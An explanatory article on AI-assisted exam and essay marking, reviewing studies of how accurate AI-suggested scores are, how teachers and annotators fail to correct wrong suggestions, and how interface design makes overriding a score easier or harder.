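# Interfaces that let human graders override AI-suggested scores

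## How AI-assisted marking works and why scores need correcting

In AI-assisted marking, a computer program reads a student's answer and proposes a score, and the grader, who is responsible for the score, keeps or changes it. The program is now usually a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude. The appeal of AI-assisted marking is that it can save time. AlGhamdi (2026) writes in *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* that grading one exam for sixty to a hundred students can take an instructor several days. Claude Code, an Anthropic tool that lets Claude open files and run commands on its own, scored sixty handwritten papers in about 45 minutes.

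Some of those scores were wrong, so it matters a lot whether graders correct them before students see them. A suggested score is one the AI proposes, either for a whole essay or for a single rubric item (one criterion in the marking scheme). A grader overrides a suggested score by replacing it with their own.

### From submission to release

AlGhamdi's exam, a computer graphics midterm at King Abdulaziz University in Saudi Arabia, had a question about a friend's misleading advice on refresh rate and frame rate. The AI tended to award the marks to answers that correctly defined hertz and frames per second but didn't address the advice, even though definitions alone did not earn the marks under the marking scheme.

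The rubric offers the first chance to prevent this, before any model has read anything. *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* (Sapkota and Murshed, 2026) proposes a workflow in which software splits the instructor's rubric into small criteria, each with a maximum number of points. The wording of each criterion matters because the student's answer would satisfy "explains refresh rate" but not "uses refresh rate to show why the advice is wrong."

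Next the model receives the answer, the rubric and a prompt, and returns a score, usually with a reason and sometimes with a confidence rating. The prompt sets how strict the marking is. Sapkota and Murshed had six model configurations grade about 28 discrete mathematics exams under a strict prompt and again under a liberal one. The liberal prompt brought the AI's exam totals closer to the human ones for every configuration, and for Claude Opus 4.7 the average gap fell from 16.3 points to 11.1. Whoever writes the prompt therefore influences scores across the exam before a grader sees any of them.

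The suggested score then appears on the grader's screen, either beside an empty score field or pre-filled in the field. A pre-filled score stands unless the grader changes it. Pre-filling saves typing, but it also makes it impossible to tell whether a grader who left the score unchanged agreed with it or never looked.

The next step is review, where the most important choice is which answers a person sees. Many workflows send only flagged cases. AlGhamdi's rules flagged any paper whose total was within two marks of a grade boundary, and 46 of the 60 papers were flagged at least once, mostly for that reason rather than because the AI was unsure. A narrower rule would have given graders less to read but left more mistakes unreviewed. Our student's paper might never be reviewed if its total was well clear of a boundary. Even if it was reviewed, the grader could still miss the error, since experiments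 have found teachers leaving wrong suggested scores in place.

After review, the score goes into the gradebook, where the software adds it to the others. If one item gets a mark too many and another a mark too few, the total still looks correct. Designers have to decide whether the system keeps an audit trail, a stored record of the suggested score, the final score, who set it and when. If the final score overwrites the suggestion, nobody can later find out whether a person changed the suggested score.

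The last step is releasing the score to the student. Under default release, the student receives the machine score unless a person intervenes, so our student would get the extra marks if the grader was too busy to check. AlGhamdi instead kept every AI score out of the official record until the instructor had reviewed it. Students then had at least five working days with their report and a scan of their paper, and any of them could demand a full regrade without giving a reason.

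### Automation bias and anchoring

Automation bias and anchoring both make it harder for graders to correct wrong suggested scores, and people often confuse the two. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output despite available evidence that it is wrong. Anchoring is the tendency to let a previously seen number influence a later judgement, regardless of where the number came from.

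Suppose the AI suggests 68 for an essay and notes that the student discusses two experiments, when the essay discusses only one. A grader who could count the experiments in the open essay, but accepts the 68 because the system has presumably checked, is showing automation bias. Another grader reads closely, spots the missing experiment and rejects the 68. She gives 62, but would have given 55 if she had not seen the AI's score. The suggestion raised her score by seven marks even though she did not trust the AI at all.

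One way to distinguish anchoring from automation bias is to change the stated source of the score. If the second grader were told that the 68 came from a colleague, anchoring should still lead her to give about 62. Automation bias should weaken when graders don't think the score came from a machine. The distinction matters for design because a remedy for one may do little for the other. Putting the evidence next to the score might help the first grader. It would help the second less because she had already found the evidence; she needed to decide on a mark before seeing the 68.

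### How close current models come to human graders

How much correction AI marks need depends on the model, the kind of work and the institution. The largest of the recent university studies is *AI in University Assessment*, a 2026 report from OpRaise, a project of ai@cam at Cambridge. According to the University of Cambridge, the study used 761 psychology essays by 125 students at three universities that had already marked them as usual. The researchers had Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 mark the essays again and combined the three marks. The combined mark fell in the same degree band (First, Upper Second and so on) as the human mark for 63% of essays at Cambridge, 53% at Nottingham and 35% at Manchester Metropolitan. The average gap between the two marks was 5.2 at Cambridge and Nottingham and 8.3 at Manchester Metropolitan. These results used the best prompting strategy the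 team could find.

On average, the AI marked essays that a human had given 75 several marks lower and essays that a human had given 50 several marks higher, so its marks bunched in the middle. Its marks also rose with essay length, sentence complexity and range of vocabulary, which had almost no bearing on the human marks.

Having the same model mark the essays again would not have exposed any of this. When OpRaise had 100 essays re-marked over five days, Gemini gave the same mark 99% of the time, Claude 98% and GPT-5.4 84%. A second model is also a weak check, because the three models agreed with one another more than with the human markers.

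*Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments* (Kay, Rutherford and colleagues, 2026) found the same bunching in a more extreme form. Researchers at Cardiff, Sheffield Hallam and Melbourne took 50 first-year bioscience essays, each marked by one academic on seven criteria. They had ChatGPT-4o and GPT-5.1 Instant mark the essays under four conditions: with the rubric alone, with the rubric and all the essays in one continuous chat, with some human marks as a guide, and with human marks plus feedback. Average overall marks looked tolerable, ranging from 3.6 below the human average to 7.3 above it. But individual essays got anywhere from 24 marks too few to 21 too many overall, and from 37 too few to 40 too many for organisation. The paper's statistical model predicts that the AI would give about 66 to an essay a human marked at 50, and about 67 to one a human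 marked at 80. Supplying human marks as a guide helped only modestly and inconsistently. Both models are well behind the current ones, so the size of the errors may be out of date, but OpRaise's newer models bunched their marks too.

Short exam answers are easier for AI to mark. AlGhamdi compared marks from Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, with his own blind marks for 20 handwritten papers in Arabic and English, each out of 20. The correlation between the two sets of totals was 0.97, and the AI gave 0.68 marks more on average. The two agreed on 99 of 100 multiple-choice answers but much less closely on other questions. On the question that required a drawing, their scores matched exactly for 11 of 20 students. *Criterion-referenceability determines LLM-as-a-judge validity across physics assessment formats* (Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) also focuses on format, comparing structured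 questions, essays and scientific plots.

The 0.97 correlation slightly overstates the agreement between AlGhamdi and the AI, because he calculated the statistics after re-examining their disagreements and changing 19 of the 440 item scores. In eight cases he raised his own score to match the AI's. In a separate set of 15 papers, where he changed no scores, the correlation was 0.95 and the AI gave an average of 1.18 more marks than he did.

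*Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (Alexander, 2026), a paper from November, includes the newest models. Part of it compares how seven models and human teaching assistants graded 56 student projects on 22 rubric items worth 100 points.

| Model | Average gap from the teaching assistants' total | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | −41.2 | 0.74 |
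| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | −21.3 | 0.71 |
| GPT-6 Luna | −40.9 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −10.2 | 0.69 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | −26.9 | 0.68 |
| GPT-6 Sol | −48.1 | 0.61 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (50 projects) | −6.3 | 0.46 |

Opus 5.5 ordered the students most like the teaching assistants did, but marked them about 41 points lower. Haiku 4.5's marks were closest to theirs on average, but it was the worst at ordering the students. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, the strictest graders in Alexander's main experiment, also produced the best projects when asked to write their own, so the table is not a ranking of judgement. The teaching assistants may well be generous, but a grader who had to uphold the course's usual standard would need to override nearly everything Opus 5.5 suggested. Haiku's suggestions would look more reasonable, and its mistakes would probably be harder to spot.

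Alexander also made seven copies of one good project and planted a different fault in each. Invented data presented as downloaded data cut the average score from 95% to 14%. The other six copies averaged between 90% and 95%, including one whose headline result was wrong (92%). Haiku 4.5 gave all seven copies 100%.

### Why a high correlation can hide wrong grades

Correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, so a value of 0.97 does not by itself show that there is little left to correct. For AlGhamdi's exam, that value follows from three standard deviations, which measure spread: 2.79 marks for the human totals, 2.74 for the AI totals, and 0.68 for the differences between them.

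(2.79² + 2.74² − 0.68²) ÷ (2 × 2.79 × 2.74) = 0.97

The correlation doesn't reflect the average surplus of 0.68 marks. (The spread of the differences is also 0.68, by coincidence.) It also doesn't take into account the grade boundaries, which were 10 for a pass, 14 for a B and 17 for an A. If an AI added exactly 0.68 marks to every paper, the correlation would be a perfect 1, but a student with 9.5 would rise to 10.18 and pass, and a student with 13.5 would get a B.

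The differences varied from paper to paper. AlGhamdi's limits of agreement, which should contain about 95% of them, run from 0.66 marks below the human total to 2.01 above it. (His discussion section reverses the direction, but the results table is correct.) If the differences follow a bell curve, which his test gave no reason to doubt, about a third of papers scored more than one mark above the human total. Many totals in this class were between 10 and 15, so a mark or two was often enough to change a grade.

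Bunched marks cause similar errors. If an AI halves every mark's distance from 60, the students stay in the same order and the correlation is again 1, but a 75 (a First at most British universities) becomes 67.5 (an Upper Second), and a failing 38 becomes a passing 49. OpRaise found that the spread of the AI marks ranged from 0.47 to 0.82 of the human spread, depending on the model and the university, so halving is near the severe end of that range.

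AI scores can move closer to human scores on average while matching their order less well. In Sapkota and Murshed's exam, the liberal prompt cut the average gap for Gemini 3.1 Pro from 12.7 points to 8.0, but the correlation dropped from 0.58 to 0.34. The size of the errors and the number that cross a boundary are more useful to a grader deciding what to check.

### What makes a score wrong

All of these comparisons treat the human mark as the right one, but human graders also disagree with each other. *When LLMs Help* (Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) compared the marks that a graduate teaching assistant, an undergraduate teaching assistant and an AI pipeline gave the same 30 submissions to a five-part proof problem. The pipeline was built on o3-mini, a small and now old model. On the quality of the solution, the two humans chose the same rubric item 87% of the time, while the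 AI matched the graduate 67% of the time and the undergraduate 63%. The humans agreed with each other only 70% of the time on one part of the problem. On the last part, they agreed 93% of the time and the AI matched either of them only 33% of the time.

The teaching assistants often disagreed because one of them had missed an error. The AI often found the error but deducted too many marks for it, or took off marks for skipped steps that the course allowed. A suggested score can therefore be wrong by one course's conventions and defensible by another's. Sometimes the human grader is mistaken, as AlGhamdi accepted in those eight cases.

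Essays are harder to mark consistently. OpRaise notes that two human markers of the same essay often agree only moderately, and that at Cambridge the AI came close to that level of agreement. Kay and colleagues acknowledge a similar limitation in their own benchmark, a single academic's mark, and cite *Marking the markers* (Rutherford, Pritchard and colleagues, 2025), in which six academics marked the same 25 bioscience essays.

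Judging a score wrong requires a reference standard, a score that people have agreed in advance to count as right. It can be a senior examiner's mark or the result of a discussion. *Use of Large Language Models for Automated Short-Answer Question Grading* describes a majority rule for short medical answers at Sorbonne University, in which the reference score is the one that at least two of three specialists gave. Any of these standards can be mistaken, but they let someone count errors before and after review, which is impossible if the only evidence is what the reviewing grader did.

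### What the override rate leaves out

Marking tools can most easily record what the reviewing grader did, usually as the override rate, the share of suggested scores that graders change. This rate doesn't by itself show how carefully graders reviewed the scores or how accurate the AI was. People may take a high rate as a sign of careful review and a low one as a sign of rubber-stamping, while a vendor may present a low rate as proof that the AI is accurate.

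Suppose 100 of 1,000 suggested scores are wrong by the reference standard. Two graders review all of them, and each changes 80, an override rate of 8%. The first grader corrects 70 wrong scores but makes 10 correct ones wrong, leaving 40 errors (30 original and 10 new). The second corrects 30 but makes 50 correct ones wrong, leaving 120 errors (70 original and 50 new). A third person who accepted every score without reading would have an override rate of zero and leave 100 errors, 20 fewer than the second grader.

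Under-correction means leaving a wrong suggested score in place or moving it only part of the way to the right one, as the anchored grader did with her 62. Over-correction means changing a suggested score that was right. The first grader under-corrected 30 of the 100 wrong scores and over-corrected about 1% of the 900 right ones, while the second under-corrected 70 and over-corrected nearly 6%. To measure these rates, someone has to assign reference scores to a sample of answers, including ones where the grader accepted the suggested score, because a log of changes doesn't include wrong scores that the grader didn't change.

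## Teachers reviewing deliberately wrong scores

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, June 2026) reports an experiment on whether teachers correct a suggested score when they can easily see that it is wrong. The researchers gave 1,339 teachers in Greece a piece of student work that already had a score of 5 out of 10, which was always wrong. Some teachers read that an AI had given the score, and others that a colleague had.

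### The task

Survey software randomly assigned each teacher to one of four groups. Each teacher saw an exercise in their own subject with a score of 5 and a list marking its five answers as correct or incorrect. In the harsh version, four answers were correct and the right score was 8, so the 5 was three points too low. In the lenient version, one answer was correct and the right score was 2, so the 5 was three points too high. The teacher then entered the score they thought the work deserved.

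This task is much easier than real grading because teachers didn't have to judge the answers. Each correct answer was worth two points, so they only had to count the correct answers and double the number. A total of 5 was possible only if an answer got half marks. The researchers deliberately made the task easy to separate teachers' reluctance to overrule the score from any difficulty in working out the right one. The stakes were also low. The median teacher finished the survey in 7.2 minutes, and the incentive was a €0.50 donation to charity.

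The main outcome is the grading fairness gap, the researchers' term for the distance between the teacher's score and the right one. A teacher who left the 5 in place had a gap of 3 in either version. In the harsh version, entering 7 left a gap of 1, and overshooting to 10 left a gap of 2. The results held when the researchers excluded scores above 8 in the harsh version and below 2 in the lenient one, so overshooting doesn't explain them.

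### How much of the error remained

| Right score | Stated source of the 5 | Average gap | Gap as a share of the 3-point error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 (harsh version) | Colleague | 1.384 | 46% |
| 8 (harsh version) | AI | 1.584 | 53% |
| 2 (lenient version) | Colleague | 1.930 | 64% |
| 2 (lenient version) | AI | 1.813 | 60% |

These averages come from the paper's table. Its text gives slightly different ones, but the differences are too small to matter.

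Teachers under-corrected harsh scores more when the scores were labeled as coming from AI, but the label didn't cause most of the under-correction. Teachers who thought a colleague had given the harsh score were still 1.4 points from the correct score on average, even though the information they needed was on the screen.

The averages don't show how many teachers left the score at 5. If every teacher in the harsh version had entered either 5 or 8, 46% would have kept the score in the colleague group and 53% in the AI group. But the same averages would result if every teacher had raised the score part of the way, to about 6.6 and 6.4 respectively. The override rate would then be 100% in both groups, even though nobody had fully corrected the score. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, a university article about the study, describes the AI label as reducing the likelihood of correction,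 but the published averages measure only how much error remained.

### Where the 22% comes from

The headline finding is that the gap for harsh scores was 22% larger under the AI label. The group averages seem to give a smaller figure:

(1.584 − 1.384) ÷ 1.384 = 14%

The 22% comes from a regression, a statistical model that estimates the label's effect while adjusting for other differences between teachers. One version compares teachers within the same county and subject area. It puts the effect at 0.264 points, or 19% of the colleague group's average. The full version also adjusts for gender, age, education, experience and how generously each teacher had graded a sample exercise at the start of the survey. It gives 0.300 points:

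0.300 ÷ 1.384 = 22%

Adjusting like this is normal, because random assignment leaves some chance differences between groups, and accounting for them can make an estimate more precise. But the adjustments raised the estimate by half the raw difference, so the exact percentage is not very reliable. The 95% confidence interval, which shows how uncertain the estimate is, runs from 0.104 to 0.496 points, or about 8% to 36%, and the raw 14% is well inside it. The evidence that the label mattered for harsh scores is fairly good, but the effect was probably only a few tenths of a point on a ten-point scale.

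### Lenient scores

For lenient scores, the gap was slightly smaller under the AI label, but the difference was not statistically significant (adjusted estimate −0.108 points, confidence interval −0.627 to 0.412). The interval includes an effect as large as the one for harsh scores, so the label may still have made a difference.

It is also less certain that the label's effect depends on the direction of the error. Goulas and colleagues report that it does, because the difference between the two versions was statistically significant in a combined model. A rough calculation from the separate results, assuming the two estimates are independent, gives a difference of 0.41 points with a standard error of about 0.28, which would not normally count as significant. The combined model could give a different result because it handles teachers from the same county together, but the margin can't be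 large.

The researchers preregistered the experiment by filing a plan before they collected the data. The public entry, *Understanding teacher perceptions of AI grading recommendations* (Goulas and Megalokonomou, 2024), describes two groups of 300 people, one told that the first grader was human and the other that it was an AI system. The planned outcome was how close teachers' scores came to the first grader's. The entry doesn't mention harsh and lenient versions, so it's unclear whether the researchers planned that comparison in advance.

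A similar gap under both labels also doesn't mean that teachers corrected lenient scores well. The paper's discussion describes teachers overriding lenient AI scores and returning to the fair grade, but its table shows an average gap of 1.813. Unless many teachers gave scores below 2, the typical score was closer to 4 than to 2.

Teachers may dislike giving very low scores. The researchers note that teachers tended to inflate grades in the lenient version and soften them in the harsh one. Raising a score brings it closer to the right answer when that is 8, but further away when it is 2. This could explain why the errors left after review were larger for lenient scores, even though the AI label had a detectable effect only on harsh ones.

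### What the teachers thought of the AI

After entering a score, teachers used a scale from −5 to +5 to rate whoever had given the 5 on ability, intent, fairness, responsibility and how well they understood the reasoning behind the score. They rated the AI less favourably than the colleague in both versions, by around two points on several ratings in the lenient version.

The difference in perceived ability between the colleague and the AI was smaller in the harsh version. Goulas et al. take this to mean that harshness signals competence, and Megalokonomou told Monash Business School that people read an AI's strictness as competence. But teachers rated a harsh colleague differently from a lenient one, and their ratings of the AI didn't change with the direction of the error. This suggests that the difference narrowed because they rated the harsh colleague lower. Perhaps teachers felt unusually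 free to overrule an unfair colleague but didn't react that way to the AI.

The researchers also ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the AI label's effect passes through each rating. It multiplies how much the label changes the rating by how much larger the gap tends to be when the rating is higher. In the harsh version, this gave 0.218 points for ability and 0.143 for responsibility, and the other three ratings had no significant role. The researchers divide these figures by the total effect of 0.300 and conclude that ability accounts for roughly 73% of it and responsibility for about 47%. The shares add up to more than 100% because the ratings overlap and the analysis takes them one at a time.

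The figure for ability has a bigger problem. It is the product of two links, so it is positive if both links are positive or both are negative. The researchers assume that both are positive: the AI label raised perceived ability, and teachers who saw more ability left more of the harsh error in place. But they also report that teachers rated the AI's ability lower than the colleague's in the harsh version. If that is right, the first link is negative, so the second must be too. Teachers who thought less of the grader's ability would then have left more of the error in place, which is the opposite of deferring to a competent machine.

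Those signs would also fit a simpler explanation, that some people give low numbers to everything, including the student's work and the person or program that graded it. In the harsh version, a low score for the work means a larger gap, so low ratings and large gaps would go together. In the lenient version, a low score means a smaller gap, which would fit the negative results the researchers found there for all five ratings. The published analysis can neither establish nor rule out this explanation.

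The order of the questions is another difficulty. Teachers gave their ratings after choosing a score, so a teacher who had just let the 5 stand had a reason to think well of its source. The researchers put the ratings last because asking for them first might have influenced the scores. They describe the mediation results as suggestive rather than as proof of a cause.

### Why distrust didn't lead to more correction

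At the end of the survey, the teachers were lukewarm about AI grading. On the same −5 to +5 scale, they averaged 0.03 on whether AI grades fairly, −1.03 on whether they would let it grade, and −1.33 on whether doing so would be ethical. Nearly half used AI at least weekly to prepare lessons, so they weren't opposed to AI in general. Megalokonomou told Dolan that "distrust didn't make them more vigilant" (*Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, 2026).

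The teachers' written comments help explain why. About three quarters of the comments that expressed reservations were about moral or ethical blind spots, such as an AI not knowing that a student had been ill or had learning difficulties, and a quarter were about technical limits. A teacher concerned about moral or ethical blind spots can still expect the AI to add up correct answers properly, which was all this task required. One teacher thought AI was fair and accurate in science but not good at grading the humanities.

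General distrust also doesn't show a grader which score is wrong. Someone who distrusts AI on principle still has to look at the list, work out the total and replace the 5, just as a trusting teacher would.

The survey averages show that the teachers as a group were sceptical and left errors in place, but not whether the most sceptical teachers corrected more or fewer errors than the others.

### Younger and more tech-confident teachers

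For harsh scores, the label effect was larger in several groups. The AI label increased the gap by 0.463 points among teachers under 51, 0.442 among those with a master's or doctorate, 0.486 among those who rated their technological literacy highly, and 0.533 among humanities teachers. The effect was small and not statistically significant among older teachers, those with only a bachelor's degree, those less confident with technology, and those teaching science or mathematics. No group showed a significant effect for lenient scores.

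Megalokonomou told Monash Business School that the people pushing AI forward in schools may be the least likely to catch its errors, but the results don't establish this. Each subgroup figure is the difference between the gap under the AI label and the gap under the colleague label. A large difference among younger teachers could mean that they left more of the AI's error in place than older teachers did, or that both age groups corrected the AI equally well and younger teachers were better at correcting a colleague. Distinguishing between these explanations would require the averages under each label for each age group.

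The differences between the groups are also uncertain. The effect could be similar in size for younger and older teachers even though it is significant only for the younger ones, and the researchers warn that some of the confidence intervals overlap, including those for age. The median teacher rated their own technological literacy at 4 out of 5, so the "low" group probably included many people who thought they were fairly good with technology. It is reasonable to conclude that confidence with technology offered no visible protection against the wrong scores, but not that it makes someone a worse reviewer.

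### What the design can and can't separate

Only the stated source of the 5 changed, so any automation bias should appear as a difference between the labels. For harsh scores, that difference was 0.2 to 0.3 points.

We can't tell from this study how much of the remaining 1.4 points came from anchoring, though the researchers describe the teachers as anchoring strongly on the score they were given. All four groups saw a 5, and there was no group that saw no score, which would have shown what teachers entered on their own. Some might have given the work a 7 even without seeing the 5, because they disliked its presentation, miscounted the correct answers, or rushed through a survey that had no consequences.

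The experiment also can't measure over-correction, because every suggested score was wrong. A teacher who ignored all suggestions and counted the answers would have done perfectly. In real grading many suggestions are right, and a warning that makes graders more suspicious could lead them to change correct scores as well as wrong ones.

The study also didn't vary the interface. Every teacher had to enter a score, so keeping the 5 took about as much effort as changing it, which isn't true of many marking tools. Each teacher reviewed only one exercise under one of the labels, so the results can't show what happens after fifty scripts, when a grader is tired or has seen the AI make the same mistake several times. The researchers acknowledge that ambiguity, time pressure and fatigue could increase or decrease reliance on AI.

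The label effect may not carry over to other kinds of advice. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) re-examines an experiment by Vodrahalli, Daneshjou, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in which members of the public gave an opinion, saw advice and then gave a second opinion. People changed their opinions by similar amounts whether the same advice was labelled "human" or "AI". But they weren't professional graders, and they had committed to an answer before seeing the advice. Either difference could explain why the label mattered less.

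### Trials with a group that sees no suggestion

Two later trials in the American Economic Association's registry include the missing comparison group. Neither appears to have published results as of early December 2026.

In *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading* (trial 16662), Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2025) planned to recruit about 1,500 teachers to grade several short pieces of work. Some would see no suggestion, some an AI score, and some the same score with a one-sentence reason and information about the task and rubric. If teachers gave a piece of work 7.5 on average without a suggestion and 6.5 after seeing a 5, the suggestion would account for one point of error. The trial also varies whether some of the AI's scores are right, so it can test whether a reason helps teachers reject bad suggestions while keeping good ones, or just makes every suggestion more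 persuasive. But it can't separate anchoring from automation bias, because it has no group that thinks the score came from a colleague.

Trial 17679 is closer to ordinary marking. In *Teacher Biases and AI*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Tajali (2026) planned to give each of 3,000 teachers a real student's handwritten answers. A thousand would mark them without AI, a thousand with an untrained chatbot, and a thousand with a trained assistant. Half of the trained assistants would give fair guidance and half would be deliberately harsh. Comparing those two halves would show how much a harsh assistant lowers scores, and comparing each with the teachers who had no AI would show whether a fair one helps. There is no lenient assistant, so the trial can't repeat the comparison between harsh and lenient errors. It also changes the student's name at random to test whether AI reduces or increases bias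 in how teachers grade identical work.

A third trial tests training rather than the AI's suggestions. *Does AI training increase teacher productivity?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) describes a planned eight-week course for 1,200 teachers, half of whom would start later and serve as a comparison group. After five weeks on using AI, 300 teachers would spend three weeks learning to check its output for errors and bias, while another 300 would learn about other digital tools. The surveys include grading tasks with AI scores of varying strictness, so they could show whether practice in checking AI output makes teachers better at correcting a harsh score.

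## When correcting takes more effort than accepting

Changing the score took the Greek teachers almost no extra effort. In many marking tools, however, accepting a suggested score takes one click or none, while changing it means opening a field, deciding on a new score and perhaps explaining it. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports a large experiment on how a small difference in effort affects people's corrections.

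### An experiment with compulsory corrections

The task was annotation, which means adding labels or values to data. The researchers recruited 2,784 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for short paid tasks. Each person saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Above each table was a figure "according to the AI" and a question about whether it was correct. The researchers wrote these suggestions themselves, without using an AI, so they could control which ones were wrong and how.

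They varied three things at random:

- **Correction:** some people only had to mark a wrong figure as incorrect, while others also had to enter the right one.
- **First impressions:** the first three suggestions were either all right or all wrong.
- **Bonus:** half of the participants could earn an extra £0.75, on top of £1.95, if their accuracy was in the top 10%.

The results cover only the last seven tables, where four suggestions were wrong and three were right. The bonus and the early suggestions made no clear difference. But people who had to enter the right figure rejected fewer suggestions, both wrong and right ones.

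Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for people who only had to flag errors, and a regression adjusting for differences between participants found no effect on accuracy. The paper's abstract mentions that they accepted more wrong suggestions, but not that they also left more correct ones unchanged.

Beck (2025), in *Improving Annotation Quality*, a dissertation containing an earlier version of the paper, gives enough detail to estimate the size of both effects. Averaged over the other two factors, having to enter a figure raised the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion by about 24% and cut the odds of rejecting a right one by about 28%. (The dissertation's table seems to show a smaller, non-significant rise in under-correction, but that number applies only to people who had no bonus and saw three right suggestions first.)

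Over-correction may have fallen because people who had to find a better figure sometimes discovered that there wasn't one. They may also have rejected fewer suggestions of every kind to save themselves work. It's hard to tell, because the researchers don't break the effect down by table.

The experiment also helps answer a question that the Greek study left open, whether sceptical people catch more errors. About 1,200 of the participants had answered a survey about AI a week earlier, and those with a more favourable view of it had roughly 38% higher odds of accepting a wrong suggestion. How long people took mattered even more. The odds of accepting a wrong suggestion were 42% to 48% lower in the three slower quarters than in the fastest. Neither result comes from random assignment, so making someone more sceptical or slowing them down might not have the same effect.

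### How far annotation resembles marking

Checking an emissions figure is much like checking a suggested score. In both tasks, a person compares a suggestion with a document, applies written rules, and keeps or rejects the suggestion. People checking emissions figures caught 82% of those with mixed-up digits and about 77% of those taken from the wrong cell, but only 31% of the errors that could be spotted only by understanding the rules. An AI grader makes this last kind of error when it awards marks for defining refresh rate in answer to a question about a friend's bad advice.

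The experiment is most comparable to grading a single rubric item, where the suggestion is either right or wrong. It couldn't capture essay marking, where a suggested mark can be off by two points or twenty and a grader can adjust it part of the way.

Participants who only flagged errors didn't have to give the correct figure, but a grader who rejects a suggested score must replace it, because every student needs one. On a yes-or-no rubric item, reversing the judgement supplies the new score automatically, while on an essay the grader has to decide on a number, which is most of the work of marking.

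The participants were also crowdworkers with no students to answer to, and they saw only ten tables. Beck and colleagues suggest that compulsory corrections could feel more burdensome in a longer task. More than half of the suggestions that counted were wrong, so participants had much more reason to look for errors than a grader using a good AI would. No group worked without suggestions, so the experiment can't show whether the suggestions helped or hurt overall.

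### Why extra effort can stop people looking

It's easy to see why a grader might notice an error and not bother to fix it. But a costly override can also discourage the grader from looking for errors in the first place. A small model illustrates this. Its numbers are invented, and it assumes that a grader who checks a score always finds out whether it is wrong. The grader checks only if

p(v − d) > k

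where

- p is the chance, in the grader's view, that the score is wrong
- v is the value of correcting a wrong score, measured as the time the grader would be willing to spend on it
- d is the extra time an override takes
- k is the time it takes to check.

Suppose the grader thinks 10% of scores are wrong, would spend up to 120 seconds to correct one, and needs 8 seconds to check each score. If an override takes 5 extra seconds, the expected benefit of checking is worth 0.10 × (120 − 5) = 11.5 seconds, which is more than 8, so the grader checks. If an override takes 60 extra seconds, the benefit falls to 0.10 × (120 − 60) = 6 seconds, and the grader doesn't check. The grader stops checking when an override takes more than 40 extra seconds.

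With the 60-second override, a grader who noticed an error would still fix it, because they would be willing to spend up to 120 seconds correcting it. Errors would remain because the grader had stopped looking for them, and the override rate would fall even though the AI hadn't improved.

Even if an override took no extra time, this grader would stop checking once they thought fewer than about 7% of scores were wrong (8 ÷ 120). As AI gets more accurate, tools will need to make checking quicker, perhaps by showing the relevant part of the answer, or direct graders to the scores most likely to be wrong. Checking an essay properly takes several minutes, so this grader wouldn't do it however easy the override was.

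*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes earlier research that explains overreliance on AI as a result of people weighing the effort of checking against its benefits. But Beck and colleagues didn't test whether people looked less carefully, because they recorded decisions rather than what people read. The dissertation mentions that participants spent more time when they had to enter corrections, but some of that time was presumably spent typing, so it doesn't show whether they checked more or less.

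Real graders may also start out more conscientious than the model assumes. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave twelve experienced graders 20 minutes to oversee an AI's marking of two exercises with 41 answers each, which left under 15 seconds per answer. Most began by marking everything again and comparing their scores with the AI's. They found this inefficient and frustrating, and afterwards talked about checking only some answers, such as those with no marks or full marks.

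Overriding a score can be emotionally difficult as well as time-consuming. One of the graders concentrated on answers with full marks, which seemed the most efficient approach, but felt bad about taking marks away from students who would otherwise have kept them. In the model, that guilt would raise d for lenient errors but not for harsh ones. It may partly explain why the Greek teachers left so much of the lenient error uncorrected.

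### Features that make overrides costly

Marking tools can add to the cost of an override in several ways, most of which a designer can fix:

| Feature | Extra work for a grader who disagrees | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate editing screen | Several clicks and a wait | Let the grader change the score where it appears, or reverse a rubric judgement with one click |
| Confirmation box for changes | Another click each time | Make the change at once and offer an undo button |
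| Total that doesn't update | Arithmetic and a second edit | Recalculate the total automatically |
| Comment written for the old score | Rewriting the comment | Highlight what no longer fits and offer a new draft |
| Compulsory reason for changes only | A sentence or more of writing | Ask about a random sample of scores, whether or not the grader changed them |

Compulsory reasons are the hardest to give up because they can help an institution answer appeals and show developers where the AI goes wrong. But if the tool requires a reason only when the grader disagrees, the grader can avoid the work by agreeing. Beck and colleagues give a required justification as an example of this burden, although they tested only the effort of entering a figure. Compulsory written reasons could well lead graders to accept more AI scores, but the experiment doesn't show how large the effect would be.

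Requiring reasons for a random sample of scores, changed or not, would remove the incentive to accept suggestions just to avoid explaining changes. Suppose a grader changes 80 of 1,000 scores and each reason takes 30 seconds to write. Explaining every change takes 40 minutes. Explaining a random 5% of all 1,000 scores takes 25 minutes, however many suggestions the grader accepts. The institution would also learn why graders left some scores unchanged. It would lose the explanations for most changes, but the tool can still keep an audit trail automatically.

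Beck and colleagues propose a more drastic solution, in which one group judges whether suggestions are right and another corrects the rejected ones. One of the workshop groups in Faas and colleagues' study also separated finding errors from fixing them. In marking, a teaching assistant could flag doubtful scores for a senior grader to mark again. The teaching assistant would have no reason to avoid flagging, since someone else would make the corrections. But two people would have to read every flagged answer, so this approach would suit long exams with few errors better than essays where the AI is often wrong.

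Two of the workshop groups instead left out buttons for accepting or rejecting individual scores. One of the resulting designs has a "change grading" button but no "accept" button. The aim was to keep graders from marking everything again. This would probably work, but as with pre-filled scores, nobody could tell which unchanged scores a grader had checked.

### Making acceptance harder instead

Another approach is to leave the override unchanged and make accepting the AI's score take more effort by adding a step. Researchers call such steps cognitive forcing functions. They interrupt a quick decision so that the person has to think, as a checklist does in medicine.

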